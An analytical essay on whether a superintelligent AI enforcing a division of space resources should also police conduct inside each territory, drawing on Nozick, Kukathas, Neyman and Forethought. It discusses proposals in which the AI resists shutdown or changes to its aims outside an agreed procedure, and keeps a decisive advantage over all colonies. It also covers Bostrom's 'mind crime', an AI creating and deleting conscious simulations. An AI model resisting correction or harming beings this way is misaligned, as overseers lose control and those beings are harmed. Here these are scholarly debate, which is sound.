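# Should an AI that enforces a division of the cosmos also police conduct inside each territory?

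## What the enforcer does and what the dispute is about

Several writers on the long-term future have proposed that people with different values agree on how to divide the resources of space before anyone sets out to take them. Such an agreement is a settlement in the legal sense, not a colony. The states, groups or individuals who sign it are its parties, and each receives a territory, which is a region of space and the resources in it. An inhabitant is any being with interests that lives in a territory, whether or not it signed the agreement.

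An agreement to divide the cosmos needs someone to uphold it. The usual candidate is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than humans at every kind of mental work. Some writers call it a nightwatchman; this report calls it the enforcer. The enforcer's mandate is the list of things it may and must prevent. Conquest and theft clearly belong on it. The disagreement is about whether the mandate should also cover what a party does to the inhabitants of its own territory, such as torturing or enslaving them.

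### Why people want to divide space

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, argues in *How to Make the Future Better* that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how people allocate them could shape the future for a very long time.

The idea of sharing out the universe goes back at least to 1986, when the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an "Inheritance Day" on which every living person would receive an equal, permanent and tradable share of the unclaimed part. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann defend the proposal on two grounds in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. First, people will need capital to live on once machines outcompete human workers, and unclaimed space is capital they can be given without taking it from anyone else. Second, the traditional way to acquire empty land, by occupying it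 first, makes rivals waste resources racing one another. They also quote the investor Jaan Tallinn's estimate that a single galaxy would give every person alive fifty star systems.

Drexler also hoped that different groups could then pursue different futures, with automated defences he called "active shields" protecting people from aggression and theft. So this early version already included an enforcer with a narrow job.

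Later writers put more weight on the fact that people want different futures. Forethought gives an example in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* Environmentalists mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems, while total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, mainly want to spread joy as far as they can. If the environmentalists keep the Earth and the utilitarians take distant galaxies, both get most of what they want. *Stratified Utopia* applies the same reasoning to a single person, whose everyday wants can be met near Earth, leaving the rest of the cosmos for their grander ideals.

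Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values may each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. For example, if two groups want the same galaxies and each has an even chance of winning a fight over them, splitting the galaxies would guarantee each group half and avoid the destruction a fight would cause.

A prominent recent version is *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It recommends, rather than predicts, a course of events called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, people hold claims on cosmic resources and may sell them for assets on Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* attacks the lasting inequality that such sales would produce, but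 credits Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues with seeing a related danger, that people who expect bargaining power to decide the shares will spend the critical years competing for advantage.

Some people doubt that any such division will happen. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the belief that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence to a lack of imagination. But people have divided territory they barely knew in the past. *Carving up the future* recalls that Spain and Portugal finished negotiating a partition of the Americas within fifteen months of Columbus's return in 1493, with no maps and no agreement that he had found a new continent.

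### Why punishment from a distance fails

On Earth, governments uphold property. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of the night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. To do that, it must also keep its monopoly on force, for instance by dismantling private militias. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) applies the idea to an ASI that keeps the peace among states on Earth while superintelligence arrives. If the ASI saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the ASI would destroy the weapons without injuring people.

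A single watchman of this kind would be too far away to help in space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026) considers an aggressor that conquers an occupied galaxy. The neighbours may need millions of years to learn of the conquest and prepare a response. Even then, nobody in particular has the duty to mount a punitive expedition, which would take a lot of resources, and each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences. Past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A radio signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and over two million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy.

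Space may turn out to be defence dominant, meaning that holding a territory is much easier than conquering it. This would largely protect star systems from invasion, but it would also protect a colony that went badly wrong. According to Forethought, such a colony could burn up resources in a race to grab as much of space as possible, create suffering on an enormous scale while everyone else looked on, or try to set off a catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light, such as vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of the physical state of empty space that would destroy every particle it reached. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately at about 25%.

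Any one colony may be very unlikely to do these things, but there would be a great many colonies. At the low end of Forethought's picture, there would be a billion galaxies with a million settled star systems in each, or 10<sup>15</sup> systems. If each had one chance in a billion of going wrong, about a million of them would. This arithmetic applies to wasteful expansion and suffering, where the risk in each system is more or less independent, but not to vacuum decay, because if physics forbids it in one place it forbids it everywhere.

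### How the nightwatchman works

Forethought, building on a remark in the space supplement to *AI 2040*, proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an enforcer, so that each colony has one from the first day. Sending enforcers later would be risky, because a rogue colony with a head start might outrun or overpower them. The first probes might have to wait until people have settled the enforcer's design and rules, and perhaps until science has advanced far enough to show which dangers it must guard against. Very slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves pose no threat and could go without an enforcer, but nobody yet knows at what point a probe becomes dangerous.

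Once the probe has founded its colony, the enforcer makes sure that nothing there can defeat it. Forethought calls this a decisive strategic advantage. To keep this advantage, the enforcer may have to watch industrial build-up in the star system and the creation of new ASIs. It allows a new ASI only if that ASI shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.

The enforcer also lets a probe leave only if the probe carries a copy of the enforcer and obeys any rules the parties have made against wasteful racing. Probes from Earth therefore carry enforcers, and the colonies they establish can launch only probes that carry enforcers too. This lets the system spread through every later generation without orders from a distant capital.

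Inside the colony, the enforcer prevents whatever its code prohibits, which Forethought thinks probably requires auditing how people use computers and other resources. It could also do optional jobs, such as collecting taxes for public goods or guaranteeing contracts. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth, who agrees to run hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) if Andy in Andromeda runs copies of Earl. The two kinds of computer look much the same from space, and if Andy cheated, Earl would not find out for two million years. An enforcer at each end could check that both keep the agreement. Legitimate authorities could also send the enforcers changes to their code, though this would raise its own difficulties.

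Forethought wants enforcers so reliable that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. With 10<sup>15</sup> star systems, each enforcer's probability of failure would have to be far below one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Identical enforcers would also share any flaw, and because they could overpower every colony, a flaw would be a disaster everywhere at once. Building them to different designs reduces that danger but raises the chance that at least one design is bad. Forethought accepts that the scheme is a lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can later change, but argues that it may be close to the smallest lock-in that avoids catastrophe.

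### Harm that crosses a boundary and conduct that stays inside

Forethought's code has three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. Seizing a neighbour's star causes harm across a boundary, and so does vacuum decay, which starts in one territory and kills the inhabitants of others. But suffering, however terrible, stays within the territory where it occurs. Forethought lists it among the "negative externalities" that a rogue system imposes on everyone else, though it harms outsiders only in the sense that they care about it.

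The expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. Forethought suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off at that point, because a disaster in one galaxy could no longer reach the rest. It adds that this would do nothing to prevent suffering. An enforcer that protects inhabitants, rather than only guarding boundaries, would therefore have to keep running.

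The line between enforcing the division and policing conduct inside each territory is hard to keep to, even for people who want a minimal enforcer. Neyman would leave ordinary murders to national governments, but he includes genocide among the catastrophes that the night watchman should prevent, and a state can commit genocide entirely within its own borders.

The line matters because division satisfies people only as far as they can tolerate what happens elsewhere. The environmentalists can ignore a distant galaxy full of happy beings. But a commenter on *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people consider others' utopias worse than nothing. Giving each side its own territory does not settle that kind of conflict.

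### Digital minds and the simulated wars

The hardest cases involve digital minds, meaning AIs, copies of human beings, or simulated people that run on computers. Whether a computer could have experiences is an open question. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) assumes that it could if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in enough detail, for instance down to single synapses. Many philosophers accept this assumption, though Bostrom grants that it is somewhat controversial.

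If the assumption holds, the numbers could be vast. On Bostrom's rough figures, all the thinking in human history amounts to between 10<sup>33</sup> and 10<sup>36</sup> operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10<sup>42</sup> every second, so it could run the entire mental history of humankind by using about a millionth of its capacity for one second. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, mentions two reasons to expect less. Energy may become a bottleneck, and welfare might depend on clock time rather than experienced time, in which case running a mind faster would add nothing to its welfare.

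A suffering risk is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. Such suffering does not require cruelty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of trillions of artificial minds doing computational labour under terrible conditions simply because that is an efficient way to get the work done.

Suppose that a party interested in ancient history runs exact simulations of ancient wars in its own territory. Its computers reproduce the brain of every soldier who fought at Cannae in 216 BC, where Hannibal's army destroyed a Roman one. If Bostrom's assumption is right, the simulated soldiers feel thirst, wounds and terror just as the originals did. They do not know that they are in a simulation, and none of them agreed to it. The party threatens no other party, since it builds no weapons, launches no probes and draws its power from its own stars.

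Bostrom considered whether advanced civilisations might all come to forbid simulations of their ancestors because of the suffering in them. He doubted it, partly because it is not clear that creating a human race is wrong, since most people think it good that ours exists. He added that even civilisations that agreed on the ban would need a social structure able to enforce it. An enforcer could be that structure, if its mandate allowed.

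### Three mandates

Under a **boundary-only mandate**, the enforcer stops only aggression, seizure and other harm that crosses from one territory into another. It would confirm that the party's computers hold no superweapon or rival ASI, and then leave the war running. Neighbours who found the war abhorrent could argue with the party or offer it something in exchange for stopping, but the enforcer would stop any fleet they sent to rescue the soldiers.

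**Universal bans** add a short list of acts that no party may commit in any territory. The space plan that accompanies *AI 2040 Plan A* takes this approach, with rules against torture and slavery. Whether the enforcer stops the simulated war depends on the wording of the ban. The historians cause the soldiers pain only because an accurate simulation includes it, and a ban on torture might or might not cover that. Forethought's ban on astronomical suffering applies only to suffering on a vast scale, so it might permit one simulation of Cannae and forbid a trillion. The party could perhaps comply by replacing the soldiers with figures that behave identically and feel nothing, but Bostrom points out that such figures may not be possible.

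**Inhabitants' rights** are a longer list of guarantees that the enforcer secures for each inhabitant, such as an exit right (an enforceable right to leave the territory) or a right not to be altered without consent. *AI 2040* lists "Universal Rights" in its epilogue, and its author suggests in the discussion of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* that forcing one's offspring to share one's own values could violate them. The simulated soldiers are inhabitants, so the enforcer would have to tell each of them that they could leave, and take out those who wanted to go. A legionary who has been told this is no longer living through an exact copy of 216 BC, so an exit right would end the exact simulation even if every soldier chose to stay. It would also end an exact simulation of a peaceful village where hardly anyone suffered.

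### Why even a border guard has to come inside

Even a "boundary-only" enforcer would have to look inside each territory as well as patrol its edge. Anyone building superweapons, rival superintelligences or unauthorised probes would do so inside a territory, and a probe that leaves at close to the speed of light gives the neighbours almost no warning. The enforcer therefore has to stop these things while they are still under construction. Forethought thinks it plausible that this would mean monitoring every large industrial facility in each star system, which brings its own dangers. Neyman's night watchman would likewise either prevent the training of competing ASIs or audit them, wherever they were.

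In the example, the enforcer may well have to examine the historians' computers whatever its mandate, because it cannot tell from a distance whether they hold Roman soldiers or a plan of attack. It may then know exactly what is happening to the soldiers, but a boundary-only mandate forbids it to intervene.

So any party that signs the settlement gives up some control over its internal affairs, and the parties must still negotiate which internal conduct the enforcer polices and for whose sake. A ban on private superweapons protects a party's neighbours, who are parties themselves and can insist on it when they sign. The soldiers whom a ban on the simulated wars would protect cannot insist on it, because they do not yet exist when the parties negotiate.

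## The case for enforcing boundaries only

Political philosophers argued for leaving other communities alone long before anyone proposed having an AI enforce the boundaries between them. They were writing about people on Earth, who can often choose where to live, or at least try to escape. The simulated soldiers of Cannae can do neither, so it matters which of the philosophers' arguments depend on choice.

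### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick ends his defence of the night-watchman state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment. Someone imagines a world with whatever inhabitants he likes. Every rational inhabitant, meaning one with the properties that give human beings their full rights, may then leave for a world she imagines, whose inhabitants may leave in turn. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its rational inhabitants are free to leave, and an "east-berlin" if some are not. He then asks which associations would last.

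An association is stable only if no smaller group of its members would all be better off in an association of their own. This rules out tyranny, because if one member exploits all the others, they can leave and form an association without him. Associations would also compete for members as firms compete for workers, so each person could expect to receive about as much as he contributes.

Nozick calls the real-world counterpart of this model the framework. It consists of many communities, which people may join if admitted and leave if they wish. A central authority stops the communities from invading or robbing one another. The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be. A community may limit which books circulate or regulate its members' sex lives, and a kibbutz may require all its members to share equally. Nozick allows this because people may contract into restrictions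 that a government would have no right to impose on them.

Nozick gives several arguments for preferring this to one good society for everyone. People differ too much for one kind of life to suit them all, and he asks the reader to picture Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra in the same utopia. People would also balance conflicting goods differently. And even if one society were best for everybody, nobody could discover it by sitting down to design it. Nozick compares the attempt to cavemen working out the best possible society for all time. He thinks it would be better to use what he calls a filter device, in which many communities try different patterns and people abandon the ones they find defective.

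The parties to a space settlement are in much the same position as the cavemen, because their rules may bind people for billions of years. But the filter works only where people can leave. A community that can keep its inhabitants in, or create new ones whenever it needs them, may last indefinitely however bad it is.

Nozick also thinks the framework could attract people who agree on little else. Some utopians just want a community of their own kind to exist somewhere. Others want everyone to join theirs, but would use only persuasion to bring that about. Both groups can support the framework, and only those who want to force everyone into one pattern have to oppose it.

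Nozick also denies that outsiders are wronged merely by knowing about conduct they detest. People in a small village have to see whatever offends them, but people in a nation usually do not, and he holds that unhappiness at the thought of nonconformists living elsewhere is neither a harm nor a violation of rights. This applies even more strongly to territories separated by light years. On Nozick's view, the neighbours of the party that simulates ancient wars have no complaint of their own, though the simulated soldiers might.

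He also argues that people try to take over a state to use its powers for themselves, so a state with few powers is the least tempting target. This argument applies only partly to a superintelligent enforcer. A party that influenced how the enforcer interprets its rules would gain less if there were few rules. But a party that rewrote the enforcer's code would control a machine able to overpower every colony, however few rules it was originally given.

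### Kukathas's archipelago

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas takes toleration further. According to the Mercatus Center's summary, his book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) treats a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy among them. He explains in Big Think's *Plato and Hobbes* that he chose the title as the opposite of Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, whose islands were labour camps that no prisoner could leave.

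The central freedom in the book is freedom of association. Norton (2021) writes in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that Kukathas values it because it serves even people who have no interest in freedom. It lets them live together by their conscience, whether or not they chose their beliefs freely. An association makes and enforces its own rules, and members who will not comply leave or are excluded. Outsiders therefore have no standing to correct a community whose members have not left it. Critics such as Baccarini and Perhat reply in *Living According to Conscience* that a right to leave is not enough for people who lack the means to use it.

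In a lecture published before the book, Kukathas (2001) drops even the requirement that members can leave, to see where the principle of non-aggression leads. He describes two societies that both accept this principle, under which nobody may start using force against another person or their property.

In the first, the Federation of Liberty, the principle governs relations between communities. People who reject liberty may form their own communities, and some of these may hold members against their will, keep them ignorant of any alternative or enslave them. Outsiders may broadcast messages to the captives, but they may not stop the community from blocking the signal. They may not invade to free the captives, but they may shelter any who escape and have no duty to send them back.

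In the Union of Liberty, the principle protects every individual everywhere. Communities can still live by strict rules, but only if their members have agreed to give up the relevant liberties. Kukathas points out that many religious groups could not operate under this principle, no province could impose a tariff or ban a drug, and even parents would come under suspicion, since they routinely restrict their children without consent. Somebody would also have to decide what liberty means and which communities violate it. That requires a central court with final authority, which the most powerful groups would probably capture.

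Kukathas thinks there is no third option. He admits that slavery could have a lawful place in the Federation, but still finds the Federation arguably preferable because he believes no power should become a final court of appeal from which nobody can dissent. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* notes that he expressly denies that the framework for utopia amounts to a minimal state. His distrust of a final authority may also explain this disagreement with Nozick.

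Kukathas's Federation is the nearest thing in political philosophy to a boundary-only mandate, but it fits a superintelligent enforcer badly because it has no supreme authority, while the settlement has the enforcer from the start. Taken at face value, Kukathas's objection to a supreme authority is an argument against having an enforcer at all. Once the parties have accepted one, he could still argue that it should settle as few questions as possible, but not that a narrow mandate avoids creating a final power.

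### A night watchman for a dangerous transition

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* moves the idea from communities to states. Neyman has in mind a period in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, people already know how to make AIs trustworthy, and the change from human decision-making to superintelligence takes only a year or two. Apart from preventing invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and rival superintelligences, his night watchman has several duties that go beyond the usual picture of a guard:

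- It watches the world, as unintrusively as it can.
- It resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, unless they follow a procedure agreed in advance.
- It blocks premature claims to space.
- It prevents other early lock-ins, including authoritarian rule that AI makes permanent.
- It stops underhanded bargaining, such as extortion.

Neyman claims three advantages for the scheme. First, some version of it could win the support of every major power. Second, it would protect humanity in the short run, because the watchman would be by far the most capable AI and would make sure it stayed that way. Third, it would lock in very little, because the watchman would keep the peace without deciding how to allocate the universe.

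The claim about lock-in depends on the watchman being temporary, or at least open to amendment. Neyman wants the major powers to be able to change its duties or retire it by consensus. He would leave the names of the United States and China out of the amendment rules, because those countries may stop mattering. People today would regret an old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican. One reader of the post objected that a global monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and suggested several watchmen with separate jurisdictions and free movement between them.

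Copies of an enforcer spread across distant galaxies would be much harder to amend or retire than a single watchman on Earth. Neyman's argument therefore gives little support to a narrow mandate meant to last as long as the settlement.

His reason for blocking early claims to space also counts against a permanent promise not to interfere inside a territory. He imagines that in 1700 England gave up Canada to the other great powers in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He argues that such a treaty would have no legitimacy today because its signatories did not speak for later people and did not understand what they were giving away. The parties to a permanent promise not to interfere also do not speak for the future inhabitants, and they do not know what kinds of mind the territories will hold.

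### The danger of outlawing something valuable

Of the arguments for a narrow mandate, the one that best suits the space settlement is that the parties' present morality may be wrong. If it is, and they write it into a code for every territory, the code may forbid the most valuable things anyone could ever do.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, raises the worry that under majority rule, a majority could ban goods that it cares little about but that a minority values enormously. In a shorter piece for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to drug laws. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelics, though someone who thinks only pleasure matters could argue that these drugs are the best goods money can buy.

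Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to doubt that today's moral agreement is a safe basis for a universal code. People agree that health and wealth are good partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement may disappear once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. People have also reflected very little so far, so their views may be close only because they have not had much chance to diverge. If there is a correct morality, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it would strike most people as alien.

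A consensus can also result from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious institution until the United States government pushed hard against it. In 1890 the Church's president received a revelation prohibiting the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their later agreement is poor evidence about who was right. An enforcer that imposed one code everywhere could produce agreement in the same way, and no dissenting territory would be left to show that the code was a mistake.

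A boundary-only mandate limits the damage from mistaken values. A party that holds them wastes or spoils its own share, while a mistake in a universal code of conduct would spoil every share at once.

How much weight the appeal to moral uncertainty deserves depends on the rule. Drug laws stop people from getting something they want, whereas bans on torture and slavery protect beings from what others do to them against their will. A torture ban could outlaw something precious only if some good requires terrible and unwilling suffering. The historians would say that an accurate re-creation of Cannae is such a good, and environmentalists might point to a wilderness with predators and parasites, which a broadly worded ban on suffering could make illegal. But a defender of either would have to argue that the good is worth what the victims go through, and appealing to moral uncertainty does not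 settle that.

Uncertainty also gives reasons to prohibit some conduct. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that much past progress came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds designed never to complain could not do it either. A code that forbids too little could therefore permit a catastrophe that no victim reports.

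Threats are a related problem. In an example from the same essay, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over resources. If the AI enforced only boundaries, she could make the threat and carry it out inside her own territory, and only the message would cross the border. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, though they doubt that every side would readily accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. An enforcer could forbid the demand and still leave Alice's treatment of animals alone. But it would then have to distinguish threats from sincere plans, since Alice could announce what she intends to do and wait for Bob to make an offer.

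### How far the defenders go

None of these writers proposes an enforcer that ignores everything inside a territory. Neyman wants the night watchman to prevent genocide and also AI-enforced authoritarianism, which a government can impose without harming any neighbour, because such a regime might never end. That reason would apply equally to a party that kept its digital inhabitants in permanent servitude.

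One reader complained to him that the rules about bargaining and space claims quietly go far beyond a night watchman's job, and that no major nation would accept them. Another asked what the watchman would do about a state that brutally oppresses its citizens, or about a persecuted region that tries to secede. An enforcer that only wants to keep the peace still has to decide whether the secession is a civil war or an international one.

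Nozick is further from the boundary-only view than his talk of a minimal state suggests. The boundaries he cares about most surround individuals, and nobody may cross them without consent. A party that enslaves an unwilling inhabitant crosses such a boundary, even if it never leaves its own star system. His central authority would also enforce each person's right to leave a community and would somehow make sure that children learn what other ways of life exist. He grants that informing them will be messy, since a community may not want its young to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

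Nozick kept to this position later in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, his view in 2001 was that ethics has several layers. The first, an "ethics of respect", is a set of negative rights (rights not to have certain things done to one), and it is the only layer that any society may make compulsory. An enforcer built on that principle would have few rules, but they would apply inside every territory.

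Kukathas does follow the principle as far as tolerating slavery, but even he says that the choice is not a happy one, and he hopes that civility and good will may soften it in practice. A boundary-only mandate for a superintelligence is therefore best understood as these arguments taken to their extreme. It transfers Nozick's respect for persons to territories and adds the supreme power that Kukathas wanted to avoid.

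### Minds created inside a territory

Both philosophers usually assume that a community's members joined it, grew up in it or could escape it. A party in space could instead design and create its own inhabitants.

Nozick saw this difficulty in his own model. Someone could imagine a world whose inhabitants want above all to live there, even though they are "abject slaves". They would never leave, so the competition that protects everyone else would not protect them. Nozick therefore rules out any world whose description logically implies that its inhabitants want to live there. He also rules out descriptions that the designer knows will cause that wish, since a designer could otherwise produce it through the inhabitants' upbringing.

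Nozick stops mentioning the constraint when he turns to the real world. The first difference he lists between the model and reality is that we cannot create all the people whose existence we desire. A party with enough computers could come close. Anyone who wanted to keep Nozick's framework in space would therefore have to turn his constraint into an actual rule against designing inhabitants to want their own servitude. Such a rule regulates conduct inside a territory, and the enforcer would have to look at how each party makes minds to apply it.

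Nozick's view of voluntary slavery supports the same conclusion. He believes a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, but he adds that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another". A party that builds a contented slave has made that choice for someone else. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick asks whether it would be all right to breed "natural slaves" who were happy with their lot, and leaves the question open.

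Kukathas's argument from conscience applies better to contented minds. It protects people who live by beliefs they never freely chose, which might include a mind designed to believe in its own service. He also mentions parents, who, like the makers of digital minds, bring someone into existence and then decide how that person will live. But children normally grow up and become able to object or leave, while the maker of a digital mind could keep it dependent for ever.

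Neither argument works well for minds that suffer and want it to stop. Kukathas considers the reply that captives in the Federation could appoint agents to rescue them, which would make the rescue self-defence. He answers that some captives cannot appoint anyone, and that would-be rescuers have no right to inspect a community's premises to find out who needs help. The second point fails in the space settlement, because the enforcer inspects large computers anyway and may already have seen the legionary at Cannae begging for his life. The legionary does not know that the enforcer exists, but he has asked for help from anyone who can give it.

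The historians could still defend their simulation without claiming that the soldiers accepted it. They could argue that an enforcer allowed to judge cruelty in one territory will sometimes judge wrongly in others, or that a powerful party will distort its judgements. Both arguments concern the reliability of whoever writes and applies the rules, so they count more against vague or ambitious rules than against a ban on a few acts that almost everyone can recognise.

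## The case for adding a few universal bans

People who want to add universal bans to the boundary rules can accept most of the arguments for leaving other communities alone. A party could still run its territory as a monastery, a monarchy or a nature reserve, as long as it did not torture or enslave anyone there.

*Carving up the future* suggests why parties with little else in common might accept such a list. Nobody knows what the best future looks like, but people agree much more closely about some futures they want to rule out. Its examples are immortal sadistic dictators, people forced to live for ever against their will, one stagnant culture everywhere, and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. It grants that some of these may be less obvious than they seem. Still, a settlement could ban such outcomes while the parties went on disagreeing about everything else.

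### Two short lists

Kokotajlo and colleagues put their bans on slavery and torture in the epilogue of *AI 2040* and its Space Governance Plan, and left them out of the main scenario. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team worried about putting off policymakers in Washington with a document that discussed which kind of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies.

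The plan presents the two rules as unfinished, since an advanced ASI might have to think hard to work out exactly what they cover. According to Forethought, the plan also discusses markets and votes as ways to decide which other acts are harmful enough to forbid.

A reader of Kokotajlo and colleagues asked why the parties should settle for two rules. ASIs good enough at philosophy to define torture could probably solve the rest of ethics with a little more time, the reader argued, and the parties could negotiate afterwards. The reply was that handing such problems to the AIs is basically the right move, and that the epilogue describes particular rules mainly to make the outcome concrete. It came with the caveat that AIs may not become competent at philosophy by default. If they don't, the parties will have to write the list of bans using roughly the moral understanding people have now, which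 is a reason to keep it short.

The third rule on Forethought's list forbids an outcome, astronomical suffering, whatever causes it. The rule applies only above a certain size, whereas a ban on torture forbids the act itself, even if there is only one victim. A ruler who tortured a thousand prisoners would break the rules in *AI 2040* but might not break Forethought's. A party that filled a million planets with starving animals might break Forethought's rule without torturing or enslaving anyone.

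Forethought also suggests that the enforcer could monitor compliance with some rules more closely than others. A few people evading their galactic taxes would do little harm, but a single attempt to trigger vacuum decay could kill everyone if the enforcer missed it. Suffering falls between the two. A hidden torture chamber is a catastrophe for the people in it, but it does not spread to other galaxies at the speed of light, as vacuum decay would. The parties could therefore accept very good but imperfect enforcement of a rule against suffering, which they could never accept for vacuum decay.

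### Is distant suffering an externality?

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it. The usual example is a factory whose smoke drifts over a town. Forethought's use of the word for suffering inside a territory needs some defence, because that suffering doesn't spread to other territories.

Conduct inside a territory might count as an externality because outsiders find it distressing, though Nozick would not accept that as a harm. If distress were enough, devout parties could demand a ban on blasphemy in other territories, vegans could demand a ban on eating meat there, and the settlement would leave nobody free to live differently.

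A more convincing version counts harm to anyone who had no say in the decision. When a ruler decides to torture the inhabitants, they suffer without having been consulted. Similarly, the factory's smoke harms its own workers as well as the town. On this reading the suffering is an externality, though it falls on the inhabitants rather than the neighbours. But the argument applies to one tortured prisoner as much as to a trillion, so anyone who relies on it needs another reason to ban only astronomical suffering, for example that looking for smaller cruelties would require too much intrusion.

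Some of the harm does reach other parties. Alice's threat to mistreat animals unless Bob paid her was one example, and Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI could use conscious simulations for blackmail in the same way. Under a torture ban, the enforcer wouldn't need to distinguish such threats from sincere plans, because nobody would pay to prevent something the enforcer would prevent anyway.

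People may also end up with copies of themselves in other people's territories. If Andy in Andromeda ran copies of Earl as part of their trade, they would be in his power. The enforcer could hold Andy to the contract, but only to the terms Earl thought to include, and the contract wouldn't bind a third party who obtained a stolen copy. A torture ban in every territory would protect the copies in each case, so even someone who cares only about himself could have a reason to want the ban.

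These selfish reasons might help persuade reluctant parties. But most of the beings who could suffer would be neither copies of anyone powerful nor useful as hostages, so the case for protecting them with a ban has to rest on their own interests.

### Why rare cruelty becomes likely

Suppose that each of a billion territories has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming grossly cruel. The expected number of cruel territories is then one thousand, by the same arithmetic Forethought uses for rogue colonies. If the chances are independent, the probability that every territory stays decent is (1 − 10<sup>-6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000,000</sup>, which is about e<sup>-1000</sup>, or one in 10<sup>434</sup>. Even a fifty-fifty chance of avoiding cruelty everywhere would require the risk in each territory to be about seven in ten billion.

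The chances may be less independent than Forethought assumes when it pictures each colony slowly drifting away from its founding civilisation. Suppose a thousand parties hold a million territories each, and each party imposes the same laws throughout its holdings. If each party has a one-in-a-million chance of turning cruel, the expected number of cruel territories is still a thousand. But there is now a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of a million or more. This still supports a ban, but as insurance against an unlikely disaster.

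The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and history suggests it is too low. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with strong psychopathic, narcissistic, Machiavellian and sadistic traits are more likely to seek power and to gain it, and they cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The twentieth century had at most a few thousand national leaders, so those three make up roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, a million of the billion territories would have such a ruler. Good institutions and honest AI advisers might lower the rate a lot, but a ruler with robot soldiers would not depend on human soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire.

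How long cruelty lasts matters as much as how often it starts. On Earth, terrible regimes end when the tyrant dies, when his subjects overthrow him, or when a neighbour invades, as Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978. Medicine may keep tyrants from dying, AI policing may prevent their overthrow, and defence dominance rules out invasion.

Readers of Kokotajlo and colleagues disagreed about whether bad cultures would last. One thought dogmatic settlers were unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years, or even a few hundred. Another replied that once people can tell an AI to keep them faithful to their religion, some believers will do so, and others will copy them to prove their loyalty.

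A simple calculation shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose each of the billion territories has a one-in-a-million chance per century of turning cruel, and cruel territories recover after a thousand years on average. Then about ten thousand are cruel at any one time. If cruel territories never recover, the number keeps growing and reaches nearly two thirds of all territories after a hundred million years. Cultural drift therefore helps only if territories can drift out of cruelty as well as into it. Under a ban, the local enforcer would end each episode of cruelty soon after it began.

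The ban would also have to last, because according to Forethought, on plausible cosmological theories the vast majority of lives might be lived after the galaxies have lost contact with one another. Switching the enforcers off at that point would spare those people the surveillance but leave them without the ban.

### Where the suffering would come from

A list of forbidden acts works best against people who intend to do harm, and much of the suffering in the future might come from people who do not. In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Baumann distinguishes suffering that somebody wants to cause from suffering that is a side effect of something else. Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) is mostly about side effects. His examples include spreading wild animals to other planets, running simulations that contain sentient beings, and building large computer systems with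 parts that can suffer.

Bostrom calls one kind of side effect "mind crime". In *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI that creates vast numbers of conscious simulated people in order to understand human psychology. It puts them in different situations, studies their reactions and deletes them when it has learned enough, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. The AI runs the simulations because the results are useful to it. It does not hate the simulated people, but its plans take no account of what they experience.

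The table compares how three bans would apply to four sources of suffering.

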